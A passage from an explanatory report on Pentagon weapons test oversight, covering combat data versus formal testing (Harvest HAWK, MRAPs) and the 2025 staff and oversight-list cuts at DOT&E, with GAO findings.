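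The Harvest HAWK is a kit that lets a crewed KC-130J tanker aircraft fire missiles in support of ground troops. The services had used it in combat since 2010 without a formal operational test. When the Navy updated the kit, it proposed only a few live demonstrations, arguing that combat had already proved the system. DOT&E analyzed the combat data and found that the missiles generally performed well, but nearly all the data came from daytime attacks on stationary targets from one altitude.

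If each of those three factors had two levels, there would be eight combinations, and the combat data would have covered one of them well. More combat of the same kind would have made the estimate for that combination more precise but added no data on the other seven. The Navy then worked with DOT&E to design a test that focused on the gaps. This is probably the best use of data from early fielding, since testers don't have to repeat conditions that are already well understood.

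Combat can also expose what tests miss. The Pentagon rushed its mine-resistant trucks, known as MRAPs, to Iraq and Afghanistan. The program office planned to test them only against explosives of the size the requirement specified, which were smaller than those the enemy was known to use. DOT&E insisted on larger ones, and in its report it credits those tests with revealing big differences in protection between models and leading to changes that likely saved lives. But DOT&E also says in the same report that "combat injuries, and not test data" proved that some models gave significantly less protection. The crash-test dummies came from the car industry and could not predict injuries from a blast under a vehicle.

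The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though the tests may have revealed damage to the trucks while missing some of the harm to people inside. Either way, the trucks show that testing and urgent fielding can proceed together, and that early use can correct a test's findings. In this case, however, the data from early use came from soldiers' injuries. Using an unmanned vehicle early usually causes less direct harm to people, but a minesweeper that leaves mines behind endangers the crews of the ships that follow it.

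So far, early fielding has not produced enough evidence to replace tests. The ten fiscal 2025 reports without enough data were based on early fielding and early operational testing. Early fielding provides data for evaluation only if someone records the conditions, the failures and the correct answers, and gives the results to evaluators.

### The 2025 staff cut

Hegseth ordered the office's reorganization on May 27, 2025. He said in the memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery. He projected savings of $300 million a year. Former defense officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the change could speed up fielding but might remove critical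 independent oversight.

Although the savings are large for a test office, they are small compared with the cost of failed programs. In 2016, DOT&E cited figures showing that the Pentagon had spent $58 billion over two decades, or about $2.9 billion a year, on programs it later canceled. The functions Hegseth cut would have covered their cost if they prevented roughly a tenth of such losses. Nobody has published an estimate of how much they did prevent, and some canceled programs failed for reasons that earlier testing would not have changed.

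Accounts of the office's original size differ. Scanlon gives a figure of 126 authorized civilian positions, while the positions listed by area in GAO's table add up to 89. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
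| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Space and cyber recovered most of their positions. The naval, air and land areas, which presumably oversee most unmanned vehicles, together fell from 48 positions to 19.

The oversight list shrank too. Lawmakers counted 94 removals from a list of 251 programs, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025), and a letter from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office dates the removals to August 7, 2025. Those removals would leave 157 programs, but the list had 173 at the end of September, so the oversight office may have added programs or counted them differently. On paper, the number of programs per civilian position rose from 2.8 in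 May to 3.8 with the partly rebuilt staff. It would have been 5.6 if the list had stayed at 251.

GAO found reasons for the removals including finished testing, canceled programs, merged entries and DOT&E's decision that it no longer needed to oversee a program. Merging two entries shortens the list without reducing the work, so the ratio of 3.8 may understate the workload.

Besides the heavier workloads and gaps in expertise, GAO reported that a stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that cuts to secure workspace had made classified work harder. The staff who assess individual programs warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. Scanlon points out that GAO identified this as a risk but did not confirm any case of it.

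No one has documented a fault in an unmanned system that DOT&E missed because of the staff cut. The Army's air-launched drones left the oversight list that summer after the Army changed how it was buying them. The Navy itself chose to approve the MQ-25 on thin data and to stop testing the mine package. DOT&E objected to both Navy decisions, though a larger staff might have objected more effectively.

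The Pentagon has published little that would help outsiders measure how the reorganization of DOT&E has affected testing. Congress gave the office 60 days from the enactment of the 2026 spending law to report on this, but it had not done so by May, and in June it was still analyzing its workforce and workload. A letter released in August by Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) said the Pentagon had still provided no analysis to justify the reorganization.

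The fiscal 2025 verdicts cannot show the memo's effect, because Hegseth signed it almost eight months into that fiscal year, and testers had planned many of the tests well before then. The share of tests judged adequate would also be a poor measure of the damage. If a smaller staff examines fewer programs, or examines them less closely, that share could stay the same or even rise while more faults go unnoticed.
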